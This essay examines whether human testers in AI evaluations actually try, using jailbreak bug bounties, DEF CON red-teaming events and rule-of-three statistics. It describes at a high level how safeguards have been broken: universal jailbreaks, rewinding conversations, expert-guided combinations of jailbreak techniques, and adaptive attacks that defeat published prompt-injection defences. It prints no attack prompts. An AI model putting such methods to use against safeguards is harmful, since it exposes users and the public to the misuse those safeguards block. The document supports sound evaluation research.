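# Verifying that human adversaries are actually trying in AI evaluations

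## What does it mean for a human tester to be trying, and why does it matter?

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence depend on people. Companies invite testers to attack an AI system before criminals do, researchers pay volunteers to answer the same questions as a model, and professionals play board games against a program. The results are used to make public claims about how safe or capable the system is, usually on the assumption that the people did their best. Few evaluators check this assumption, and the same result can mean quite different things depending on whether it is true.

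In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model with safeguards (measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help) against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic and the firm Gray Swan tested these safeguards with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a working attack. Such an attack, called a jailbreak, is an input that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the release, counts about 100,000 attempts in the public part of the bounty and estimates that they took "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they broke two individual tasks. Anthropic's launch announcement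 cited "over 1,000 hours of testing".

One explanation is that the safeguards are very hard to break, and the other is that a good part of those hours did little to test them. Dividing the hours by the attempts gives 36 seconds per attempt. The same totals could come from quick, clever trial and error or from people resending an old prompt with one word changed.

A model that beats the average paid participant may have beaten someone who wasn't trying. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer test questions with and without a chatbot, recruited workers on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and paid each of them $5 for finishing. In a first pilot with 100 people, correct answers earned nothing extra. A second pilot rewarded correct answers, and mean accuracy on mathematics questions was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons. This is modest evidence that the reward helped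 (a fair coin lands heads at least 19 times in 27 about 3% of the time), and the researchers describe the improvement as small. Still, if a model had narrowly outscored the people in the first pilot, the result could mean that the model is better at mathematics than they are, or that they were only there for the $5.

### The people involved

A red teamer is a person asked to make an AI system fail or break its rules, in order to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, testers typically learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies until it does it.

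A baseline participant does the same tasks as an AI system so that researchers can compare the two. Researchers ask participants to answer correctly, or sometimes to finish as fast as they can while still doing good work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it.

An uplift trial compares people working with AI to people working without it. Participants have to do the task as well as they can with whatever tools their group has. An opponent who plays, bargains or debates against an AI system has to try to win.

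### What counts as trying

Time is the most obvious part of trying. A tester paid for ten hours may work for six. Studies tend to report time because they can count it, but even that count is rough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that red teamers spent 4,720 hours on an earlier bounty, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated the estimate on self-reported hours and warn that it may be systematically too high.

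Someone can also be at the keyboard without concentrating on the real task. A red teamer may paste in prompts from the internet while watching a football match, and a baseline participant may pick the first answer that looks plausible. In the *ChatBench* pilots, conversations with the chatbot grew slightly longer once participants earned money for correct answers, which is weak evidence that they were engaging more.

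Trying also depends on what the tester is aiming for, since someone can work long hours with full concentration on the wrong target if it pays. Where a bounty rewards small breaks, a sensible red teamer may collect a few of them and not attempt a universal jailbreak. Someone who finds a serious break may keep it secret because it is worth more elsewhere. In the Fable 5 bounty, both successful attacks were on the simpler tasks in the set. The testers may have chosen whatever was easiest, but the result is equally consistent with the harder tasks being better protected.

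A study's nominal effort, T, is the number of hours it reports or pays for, whatever people did in them. The effort fraction, e, is the average value of one of those hours, from 0 (no effort) to 1 (full effort at the real task). Effective effort is the product, eT. If e were, say, 0.3, the bounty's 1,000 nominal hours would amount to 300 effective hours.

Published figures are almost always about T. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's successor, reports that one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Both numbers are nominal. The value of e also depends on the claim being evaluated, so it can vary even for the same person or team. An hour spent hunting for small breaks may count in full towards a claim about single tasks but for almost nothing towards a claim about universal jailbreaks.

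### Skill, access and the clock

People can try as hard as anyone could ask and still fail, for reasons that have nothing to do with effort.

Testers who are trying can still fail because they lack skill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming of several successive safeguard systems at Anthropic, all meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. For one system, bounty participants found no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. A footnote adds that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though this took "substantial effort and automated tools". The experts had more skill and better equipment, and they put in a lot of work, but the published account doesn't show how much each of these contributed. It would be unfair to conclude that the bounty participants were slacking,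 but a system can evidently be breakable even when bounty participants fail to break it. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the paper's final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, using the same method that had missed the earlier system's jailbreaks.

Access, meaning what the organiser lets the tester use, limits what even a determined tester can find. Anthropic lists several such limits for the Fable 5 bounty. Participants had no programming interface to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. The public participants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's own automated attacker, an AI agent that could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks. The bounty's rules prevented human participants from using that method,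 however hard they tried. A separate CSET article on red-teaming tools gives the example of a bank that wants to test its vault. If the bank is worried about cat burglars, it gives the red team lockpicks and rope, and if it is worried about con artists, it gives them personnel files. The same team, trying equally hard, will find different weaknesses depending on what it is given.

The time testers are allowed matters separately from the time they choose to put in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also examined Fable 5's safeguards before release. Its red teamers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they had extended it to parts of longer tasks, though not reliably to whole ones, and they were still testing when the model was released. The institute called the testing window compressed. It added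 that the time and effort spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were relative to others, because its staff had been adapting their methods to an unfamiliar setting.

Another outside tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks against an older set of safeguards, which took an average of 27 self-reported hours to find. If those red teamers had stopped after 20 hours, they would have missed at least one of the four. The comparison is loose, since one test concerned hacking and the other weapons, but it suggests that a failure after 20 hours rules out little.

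Reports of human baselines often omit the time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for AI models that handle images and text. Of the 49 that give a human baseline, only one states a time limit for the people who produced it. If the human score in one of the other 48 is low, readers can't tell whether the questions were hard, the people were careless, or they ran out of time.

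The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An organiser can fix a lack of skill by recruiting better people, and limits on access or time by loosening the rules, but neither remedy helps if the testers are not trying.

### Why effort is hard to see

Economists speak of hidden action when one party pays another for work and can observe the result but not the work itself. The result also depends on luck and the difficulty of the job, so the payer cannot infer effort from it. A shop owner with twenty salespeople can partly solve this by comparing them, because someone who sells nothing all year stands out. Such comparisons mostly don't help in red teaming, because testers who work hard against a good safeguard normally find nothing, as do testers who don't try. Worse, an organiser that is also the developer has little reason to look for idle testers, because it hopes the testing will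 find nothing.

Changing how testers are paid changes the effort problem without solving it. The private part of the Fable 5 bounty, in which participants attacked Fable 5 itself, drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic then continued it as an hourly-paid engagement because of the difficulty and because it wanted to keep participants engaged. That makes sense, because people whose only reward is a prize they don't expect to win will drift away. An hourly wage gives them a reason to stay, but the organiser still has to check how they spend the time.

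Credentials also say little about whether a tester is trying. CSET notes that organisers can choose human testers by education, career experience, research record and reputation, and then expect thorough work from them. But these credentials are mainly evidence of skill, and even a distinguished expert can put in little effort on a given day.

Participants' answers can reveal some of their behaviour. *ChatBench* checked whether participants were using the chatbot provided rather than an outside tool. Of 66 cases in which a person answered wrongly alone and then correctly with the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63. This is good evidence about which tool people used, but little evidence of how carefully they read its output.

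An organiser can at least look at logs, but someone outside the company who reads a system card has only the totals. That reader would need an effort guarantee, meaning evidence available to outsiders that effective effort was at least a stated amount. An estimate of hours is not enough, because it does not establish the value of e.

### Which way low effort pushes the result

| Role | What low effort does | Usual effect on the conclusion |
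|---|---|---|
| Red teamer | Finds fewer and weaker breaks | Safeguards look stronger than they are |
| Baseline participant | Lowers human scores or lengthens human times | AI looks more capable, compared with people, than it is |
| Trial participant | Weakens whichever group slacks | AI's benefit looks too large if the group without AI slacks, too small if the group with AI does |
| Opponent | Loses more often or plays worse | AI looks like a stronger player than it is |

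Low effort in the first two rows skews a danger assessment in opposite directions. Half-hearted red teamers make a system look safer than it is, while half-hearted baseline participants can make it look more dangerous. No blanket correction for low effort will therefore err on the side of caution. Both errors favor a company with a product to sell, because they make its safeguards look strong and its model look capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, notes the risk from baseline participants. At a minimum, it calls for reporting how much time participants had for the task, and it also mentions money incentives and the time people actually spent on a typical question.

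In every row, low effort can hide a success but can hardly produce a false one. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but does not guarantee that there is none. The UK institute's jailbreak drew out answers that the safeguards should have blocked, which showed a weakness regardless of how hard anyone had worked. Likewise, if baseline participants score 90% without cheating, people can do the task at that level, whereas a score of 60% shows only that they can do at least that well.

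A claimed success needs checking, but it produces outputs that can be examined. After Fable 5's launch, a researcher announced a jailbreak. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic examined the examples, attributed some of the outputs to other sources, and found only publicly available information in the rest. A failed attack leaves nothing comparable to examine. CSET treats a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works, but it is evidence only if the burglars were trying, and its strength depends on how likely a real attempt would have been to succeed.

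Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July 2026 a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". In September Anthropic still knew of no jailbreak for Fable 5 in its most severe category, so the bounty's finding about universal jailbreaks may well stand. But because the effort fraction is unknown, we can't tell from the published record whether bounty participants would have found the technique that prompted the controls first if they had worked harder.

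## What does a failed attack show when effort is unknown?

Reliability engineering, which measures how often machines and programs fail per hour of use, offers a simple way to quantify how much a failed attack shows. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed a similar measure for security, with attackers' effort in place of hours of use. Hours of use show very little about security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach.

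### Breaks per effective hour

Suppose testers find breaks at random, at a constant average rate of λ per effective hour. If they work T nominal hours at an effort fraction of e, they put in eT effective hours and find λeT breaks on average. The chance that they find none is exp(−λeT), which is 37% when the expected number of breaks is one and 5% when it is three.

Testers who find nothing can therefore rule out high values of λ, because a high rate would very likely have produced a break. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that had less than a 5% chance of producing no breaks. Setting that chance, exp(−λeT), equal to 0.05 gives λeT ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/(eT).

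*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Under this rule, the risk after n operations without the complication could still be as high as 3/n, so a surgeon with 300 such operations can't rule out a risk of 1 in 100. The surgeon at least knows that all 300 operations took place, but someone reading about 300 hours of red teaming doesn't know how many of those hours went into real attempts.

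If testers spend 3,000 nominal hours without finding a break, and they gave full effort throughout, the bound is one break per 1,000 effective hours. If e was 0.2, they worked only 600 effective hours and the bound is one break per 200. At e = 0.05 it is one per 50, which is little more than a working week for one person. Even the lowest of these rates still leaves a substantial risk, because λ is an average and attackers can work in parallel. At that rate, a hundred determined attackers working 30 hours each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one break.

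A reader can't tell from the blank result which of these cases is true, because λ and e enter the formula only as a product. A system that breaks once per 1,000 effective hours has a 5% chance of surviving the exercise if the attackers give full effort, and a system that breaks five times as often has the same chance if they give a fifth of their effort. Extending the exercise narrows the range for λe but doesn't separate λ from e, so if e could be as low as zero, λ could still have any value.

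Successful attacks don't have this problem, because e can't be more than 1. If testers break a system once every 100 nominal hours, the rate per effective hour is probably at least that high. A claim that a system is strong, however, requires a lower bound on eT. A guarantee of 500 effective hours would put the upper bound on the break rate at 3/500 per effective hour, whatever the nominal total was. The nominal total is often uncertain too. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives an interval whose upper end is more than twice its lower end, and any bound calculated from it is just as uncertain.

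Automated attacks remove part of the difficulty, because a log records exactly what the program tried. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed combinations of known jailbreak techniques against several companies' flagship models. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the rule of three, the researchers estimated that the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method was above $14,200 in each domain against either model. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they estimated costs between $102 and $206 in four of the domains.

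In biology, the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Fable 5, and both have the same bound of $14,200. The method should behave this way, but the result is easy to misread. When researchers find no jailbreak, the figure depends on how much testing they did, so two systems of very different strength can get the same figure.

### What a blank result does to belief

The bound treats e as a known number. A reader who doesn't know it can instead assign probabilities to the possibilities and revise them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In a simple version, the system is either robust or weak and the team is either trying or idle, with even odds on each and no connection between the two. A trying team finds a weak system's flaw 90% of the time, an idle team finds it 5% of the time, and nobody ever breaks a robust system. These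 numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Imagine 400 such evaluations, with 100 of each kind:

| System and team | Evaluations | Evaluations with no finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robust system, trying team | 100 | 100 |
| Robust system, idle team | 100 | 100 |
| Weak system, trying team | 100 | 10 |
| Weak system, idle team | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 400 | 305 |

Of the 305 evaluations with no finding, 200 involve a robust system, so a reader who knows only that the team found nothing should raise their belief in robustness from 50% to about 66%. If the reader also knows that the team was trying, the figure is 91%, because 100 of the 110 evaluations in which a trying team found nothing involve a robust system. If the reader knows that the team was idle, the figure is 51%, so the failed attack is almost no evidence of robustness.

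In the same table, only 110 of the 305 blank results come from trying teams, so a blank result should lower belief that the team was trying from 50% to 36%. On these numbers, a blank result is mild evidence that the work was not thorough.

Hiring the same team again adds little evidence of robustness. Suppose the team's effort stays the same and each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Belief in robustness rises to about 69% after a second failed attack, and only to about 77% after ten. By then the reader is almost sure that either the system is robust or the team is idle, and further tests by an idle team can distinguish these possibilities only slowly. Learning that the team had tried the first time would have been more informative than all nine repeats.

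The starting odds also matter. Someone who is 20% confident that a safeguard is robust ends at 32% after one failed attack by a team of unknown effort, and at 71% if the team was certainly trying. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have never yet occurred, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should start from what they actually know rather than from a neutral or cautious position. For a red-teaming result, that would mean using the record of similar safeguards and what is known about how such teams usually work.

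### When hours don't add up

A constant rate means that a tester's hundredth hour is as likely to produce a break as the first. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the rate is constant. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so the rate should fall as they run out of good ones. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should raise the rate. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords from a fixed list without repeating any, so that each wrong guess makes the next one more likely to succeed. They thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel, but said experiments were needed to find out.

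In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to suggest that an attacker goes through a learning phase with few successes, a standard phase with many more, and finally an "innovative" phase in which successes are again rare. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted a constant rate. This supports the formula for people who have already got past the learning phase, but it is less helpful for a bounty, because many participants may never reach the standard phase.

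If everyone succeeds at the same constant rate, only the total number of effective hours matters. A hundred people working ten hours each are as good as ten people working a hundred hours each. Littlewood and colleagues derived this result from assumptions they called "very naïve", and asked whether the result was reasonable.

Total hours are a poor measure of how thoroughly a system was tested if attackers need time to learn. Suppose that a tester always works at full effort but has no chance of finding a break in the first 20 hours, and afterwards finds one per 100 hours on average. A hundred people working ten hours each would find nothing. Ten people working a hundred hours each would have 800 useful hours between them and should find about eight breaks. A report would give the same total for both exercises, 1,000 hours.

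Published discovery times suggest that finding a universal jailbreak can take a long campaign. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the only universal jailbreak of one safeguard system took 100 hours to find. The only serious break of their final system, an attack that worked on at least six of eight target questions, took 30 hours. These times come only from people who succeeded, so they leave out any attack that would have taken longer than anyone was willing to work.

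Differences in skill favour larger teams. For example, an organiser might pick ten testers at random from a population in which one in ten can break the system, at an average of one break per 50 hours, and the rest never will. If each tester works 100 hours, the average rate across the population implies two expected breaks and a 14% chance of none. The true chance of none is about 40%, mainly because 35% of such teams have no skilled tester. Spreading the same 1,000 hours over a hundred people would lower the chance of no breaks to 16%, provided that ten hours is enough for the skilled testers to get started. The best use of a fixed budget depends on whether the bigger obstacle is rare talent, which favours more people, or the time testers need to learn, which favours longer campaigns.

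Timm and colleagues found that an attacker's skill can greatly change how often an attempt succeeds. When a program combined jailbreak techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal against Grok 4.5. When experts guided the choice, 385 of 500 were. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. Expert guidance made a combination roughly 12 times as likely to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini, although both approaches tended to find the same weak points. Both approaches failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more informative than a failure of random search alone would have been. But the researchers left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, so the bound doesn't cover attackers who use them.

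So λ depends on both the system and the kind of attacker. Bounty participants sent about 569,000 queries to one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their success rate is about one per 190,000 queries. That bound could be accurate for bounty participants and still not predict the success rate of the outside experts who broke this system.

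Duplicated work causes a similar problem. If ten people each try the same hundred passwords, they have made a thousand attempts but tested only a hundred passwords. Timm and colleagues correct for duplicates among successful jailbreaks, counting ten variations on one idea as close to a single discovery. Their correction ignores duplicates among failures, so it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

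### Comparing two systems

People often use red-teaming results to decide which of two systems is safer, and unequal effort can reverse the answer. Suppose system A breaks once per 100 hours of full effort and system B once per 200, so B is twice as strong. Each gets 1,000 hours of testing. The people attacking A give a tenth of their full effort and should find one break, while the people attacking B give four fifths of theirs and should find four. A then looks four times as strong as B, and it has a 37% chance of showing no breaks, against 2% for B. The ranking tends to reverse whenever the gap in effort is larger than the gap in strength.

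Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem with four successive safeguard systems, which had received different amounts of red teaming, so they reported serious breaks per thousand queries. Testers found two serious breaks in 226,000 queries to one system and five in 569,000 queries to its successor. The rates are almost identical, at 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand, although the raw counts make the successor look worse.

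The oldest system had 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries and the newest had one in 198,000, a rate 3.7 times lower. The two could be equally strong if the average query to the oldest system was as good an attempt as 3.7 queries to the newest. This is less likely because the organisers had changed the bounty by raising the rewards for universal attacks and giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, which should have made later queries more useful. Chance is harder to rule out, because if the two systems were equally breakable per query, a split of the 14 breaks at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time.

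Automated attacks can mislead in the same way. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) lists varying attack budgets as one reason comparisons of attacks and defences are unfair. It also shows that equal budgets aren't enough. In one of its experiments, mishandling the spaces between words cut an attack's success rate by 28%. Like an idle tester, a program with such a bug uses up its whole budget and finds less than it should.

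The system under test can affect how hard people work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, considers a system that bans attackers' accounts. Red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results become more erratic. The paper proposes letting them continue, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. Another red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. Bans also slow down real attackers, so an evaluation should give some credit for them, but unless the delay they cause is measured separately, a strict system could look hard to break mainly because its testers had given up.

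Rule-of-three bounds can also mislead when testers have broken only one of the systems being compared. If they find no break in system A in 100 effective hours and one break in system B in 50, the upper bound for A is three breaks per 100 hours and the best estimate for B is two. A reader who compared those figures directly would rank B as safer, even though A was tested for twice as long without a break. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about mixing methods in this way. A comparison should use the same kind of estimate for both systems.

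### Unbroken prize challenges

In the 1990s, sellers of security products offered prizes of up to a million dollars to anyone who could break their products, and when nobody did, they advertised the products as secure. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) argued that such contests were a terrible way to demonstrate security.

One of Schneier's complaints about prize contests was that their rules rarely resemble a real attack. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted message and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, and Schneier reports that everyone agrees it was badly flawed.

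He also pointed out that nobody controls what the contestants do. He asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they might all try the same things or be incompetent.

Schneier argued that prizes are usually too small for the work involved. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent codebreaker, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work if the codebreaker is sure to win. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning should value the same prize at $1,000, or one day's work. The top rewards in Cunningham and colleagues' bounties were $25,000 to $35,000. Even at Schneier's 1998 rate, a participant with a one-in-ten chance at the larger sum could justify 28 hours, about as long as the quicker successful attacks took, but far less than the 100 hours spent on another. Participants may also enjoy the work or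 want the reputation.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on an internet mailing list, added that a capable contestant may keep a successful attack secret until the product is on sale. The organiser then receives no report of a break, even though someone has already broken the system.

Schneier fairly concluded that an unbroken contest proves nothing, but it can still be evidence that a system is strong. How much evidence it provides depends on how likely a weak system would have been to survive. Starting from even odds, if a weak system had a 90% chance of surviving, an unbroken contest raises the probability that the system is strong to only 53%. If the chance was 30%, the probability rises to 77%. A weak system's chance of surviving the FEAL contest was probably near 90%. The chance might be closer to 30% for a challenge that runs for a year, gives full access, pays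 enough to cover months of work and attracts recognised specialists, though nobody has measured it for either kind of contest.

Schneier's exceptions fit this reply. He called the challenges run by the company RSA, which invited people to factor large numbers or search for secret keys, fair and good. He thought they worked because researchers were already interested in those problems, and the prize money merely drew attention to them. He also wrote that the true measure of trustworthiness is how much analysis people have done, which is close to effective effort in this model. The remaining disagreement is whether a prize can buy enough effective effort.

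An organiser can sometimes find signs of effort in the results. If participants find several smaller breaks but no universal jailbreak, as happened in Anthropic's bounties, at least some of them were trying. An organiser could get the same evidence more reliably by planting flaws for participants to find. Both methods show only that participants did the kind of work that leads to the smaller break or planted flaw.

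## When have red teamers tried less than the headline suggests?

Accounts of red-teaming exercises usually lead with a large number of attacks, messages or people. A few also report what the testers earned, how long they had and what they chose to attack, which gives a rough idea of how much work the testers did.

### Paying by the conversation

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming exercises. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make its early language models say harmful things. They produced 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, usually one to four turns long.

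Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so a conversation typically took six minutes or less and paid under $2.

About 50 of the 324 people produced about 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. But the busiest weren't necessarily the most diligent. Some workers sent the same sentence repeatedly, changing only a few words each time. Ganguli and colleagues call this low-quality data and attribute it to the pay on Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time.

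The motive for low effort is unusually well documented here, because the transcripts contain the repetitive attacks and the payment rule rewarded them. Such attacks could still be a small share of the total, since Ganguli and colleagues attribute them only to "some" workers.

There are also signs that many workers were trying. They had to write a plan before each attack and keep to one topic per conversation. They generally said they enjoyed the work, and they rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Those ratings are weak evidence, though, because three reviewers who re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed with the workers and with each other about what counted as a success.

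These problems probably don't undermine the study's main comparison. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to workers at random and didn't tell them which one they were attacking, so careless attacks should have been spread about equally across the models. The main results also held after they adjusted for very prolific and very effective workers, including the finding that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

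The crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts but still missed important weaknesses. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found successful kinds of attack that appeared nowhere in the dataset. None of the crowdworkers had tested the models' ability to write harmful code.

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from most of the leading AI companies. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, called it the largest public exercise of its kind. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 people and 164,208 messages. The message count is slightly lower than the headline's and includes the chatbots' replies, so the average participant typed about 37 messages.

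Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. If everyone had taken exactly one session, each person would have had less than two and a half minutes per task, and the whole event would have totaled about 1,870 nominal hours.

Technical problems used up some of that time. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by the event's host, AI Village, describes login failures on the first day, a network outage of about half an hour and a slow, frustrating website.

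The prizes can't have motivated many people. The three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500, so the prizes came to about $6 per participant. Malware News described people queueing for an hour or more for a 50-minute session, some of them several times, reportedly including all three winners. The repeat visits are hearsay, but they are consistent with the scores. The judges accepted 21 of the 24 conversations the top scorer submitted, while the average participant had about one accepted.

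The participants were keen, but their experience varied widely. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* quotes an 11-year-old who was proud of breaking "probably seven AI" and a veteran of twenty years of hacking competitions who was often stumped. Participants chose their own tasks, and they held 1,069 conversations on a geography task rated for beginners and 414 on a language task rated for experts. A points table and a short session both favour quick tasks, though people may simply have found the geography task more fun.

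Even the reported figures are uncertain. The slides give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but their totals imply 7.8. They also report that judges accepted 45% of submissions, but the totals imply 42%.

The 2,702 accepted submissions still count, but 50-minute sessions reveal very little about attacks that take days to develop, as some universal jailbreaks have.

### What organisers changed

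Both exercises belong to an early period, and organisers have since moved towards fewer people, longer campaigns and larger rewards.

The 2024 DEF CON event had 495 participants and a single target, the open model OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), participants could earn cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to change, and Fortune (2024) reported bounties of $50 and up. CSET (2024) described the event as less flashy and more procedural than the one before, with a focus on reporting flaws properly.

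Anthropic (2025) limited one of its bounties to invited participants and asked for experienced red teamers. Public contests also continued on a larger scale. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and broke each model at least once. They averaged more than 600 attempts per person, compared with 37 messages at DEF CON.

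An average can still hide many people who barely took part. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports on a contest with more than 200 players, in which completion fell from about 98% on the first task to about 34% on the last. Roughly a third of the players solved everything, and many solved very little. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, attributes this to differences in skill. But some players may just as well have lost interest, and completion rates can't show which explanation is right.

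Red teaming still has no standard amount of time or pay. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the longest limit was 160 times the shortest, and both exercises would count as red teaming. Incentives included fixed payments, prize money and appeals to help make AI safer. Some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

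The same researchers ran an experiment that makes it harder to infer effort from results. They gave an automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions, kept the attack method the same, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Very specific and very general instructions both did better than those in between. The attacker was a program, so motivation can't explain the differences. A human team that finds little may likewise have had unhelpful instructions, and this could be why nobody in the 2022 study asked for harmful code.

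### The charge of security theatre

Two years before that review, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) raised a broader objection in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six exercises, including the crowdworker study and DEF CON, along with the research literature. They concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a measure that reassures people more than it protects them.

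They argue in part that "red teaming" is too vague a term to regulate with. A 2023 US executive order mentioned it eight times without specifying who should do it, what resources they should have or how they should report their findings. Companies could therefore meet the same requirement with very different amounts of work. Disclosure was also limited, as only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful outputs.

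Feffer and colleagues found that crowds of testers with little time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so areas that take more work could go completely untested. The task counts from DEF CON and the template attacks of 2022 fit this finding. But those are only two exercises, and in both the organisers let people choose what to attack. Assigning testers to the harder areas might have fixed much of the problem, even if they had worked no harder.

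The charge is also narrower than the phrase suggests, because Feffer and colleagues call red teaming a valuable idea and object mainly to the claims that companies and officials base on it. They propose a list of questions for organisers, including what incentives participants have, whether their time is limited and whether their resources match a real attacker's. An outsider could use honest answers to learn the nominal effort and roughly estimate the effort fraction.

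Supporters of public exercises mostly defend them on other grounds. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't red team at scale internally and needs people with different backgrounds. One participant, who runs an arts and culture group in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about a figure from Oklahoma's early history and got a flattering answer that left out his role in racist laws. A German-speaking doctoral student found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that public participation can also give community concerns more weight and make people more aware of how these systems fail.

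These are good reasons to hold such events. Someone with the right background can find a new kind of failure in a few minutes, and the finding is useful whether or not the other 2,000 people tried. But it is misleading for a company to cite the attendance as evidence that its model is hard to break.

### Researchers who attack their own defences

Academic papers on defences have a conflict of interest that a public contest doesn't. The person who invents a defence usually tests it too, and a test that breaks it may cost them a publication. (A red teamer who owns shares in the developer has a similar conflict, which a rule against holding equity can remove.)

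*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%.

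The earlier tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and gave themselves plenty of computing power. Running an old list takes little work, and it can produce a reassuring number even when there is no defence at all. Their results for one model, GPT-5 Mini, illustrate this:

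| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

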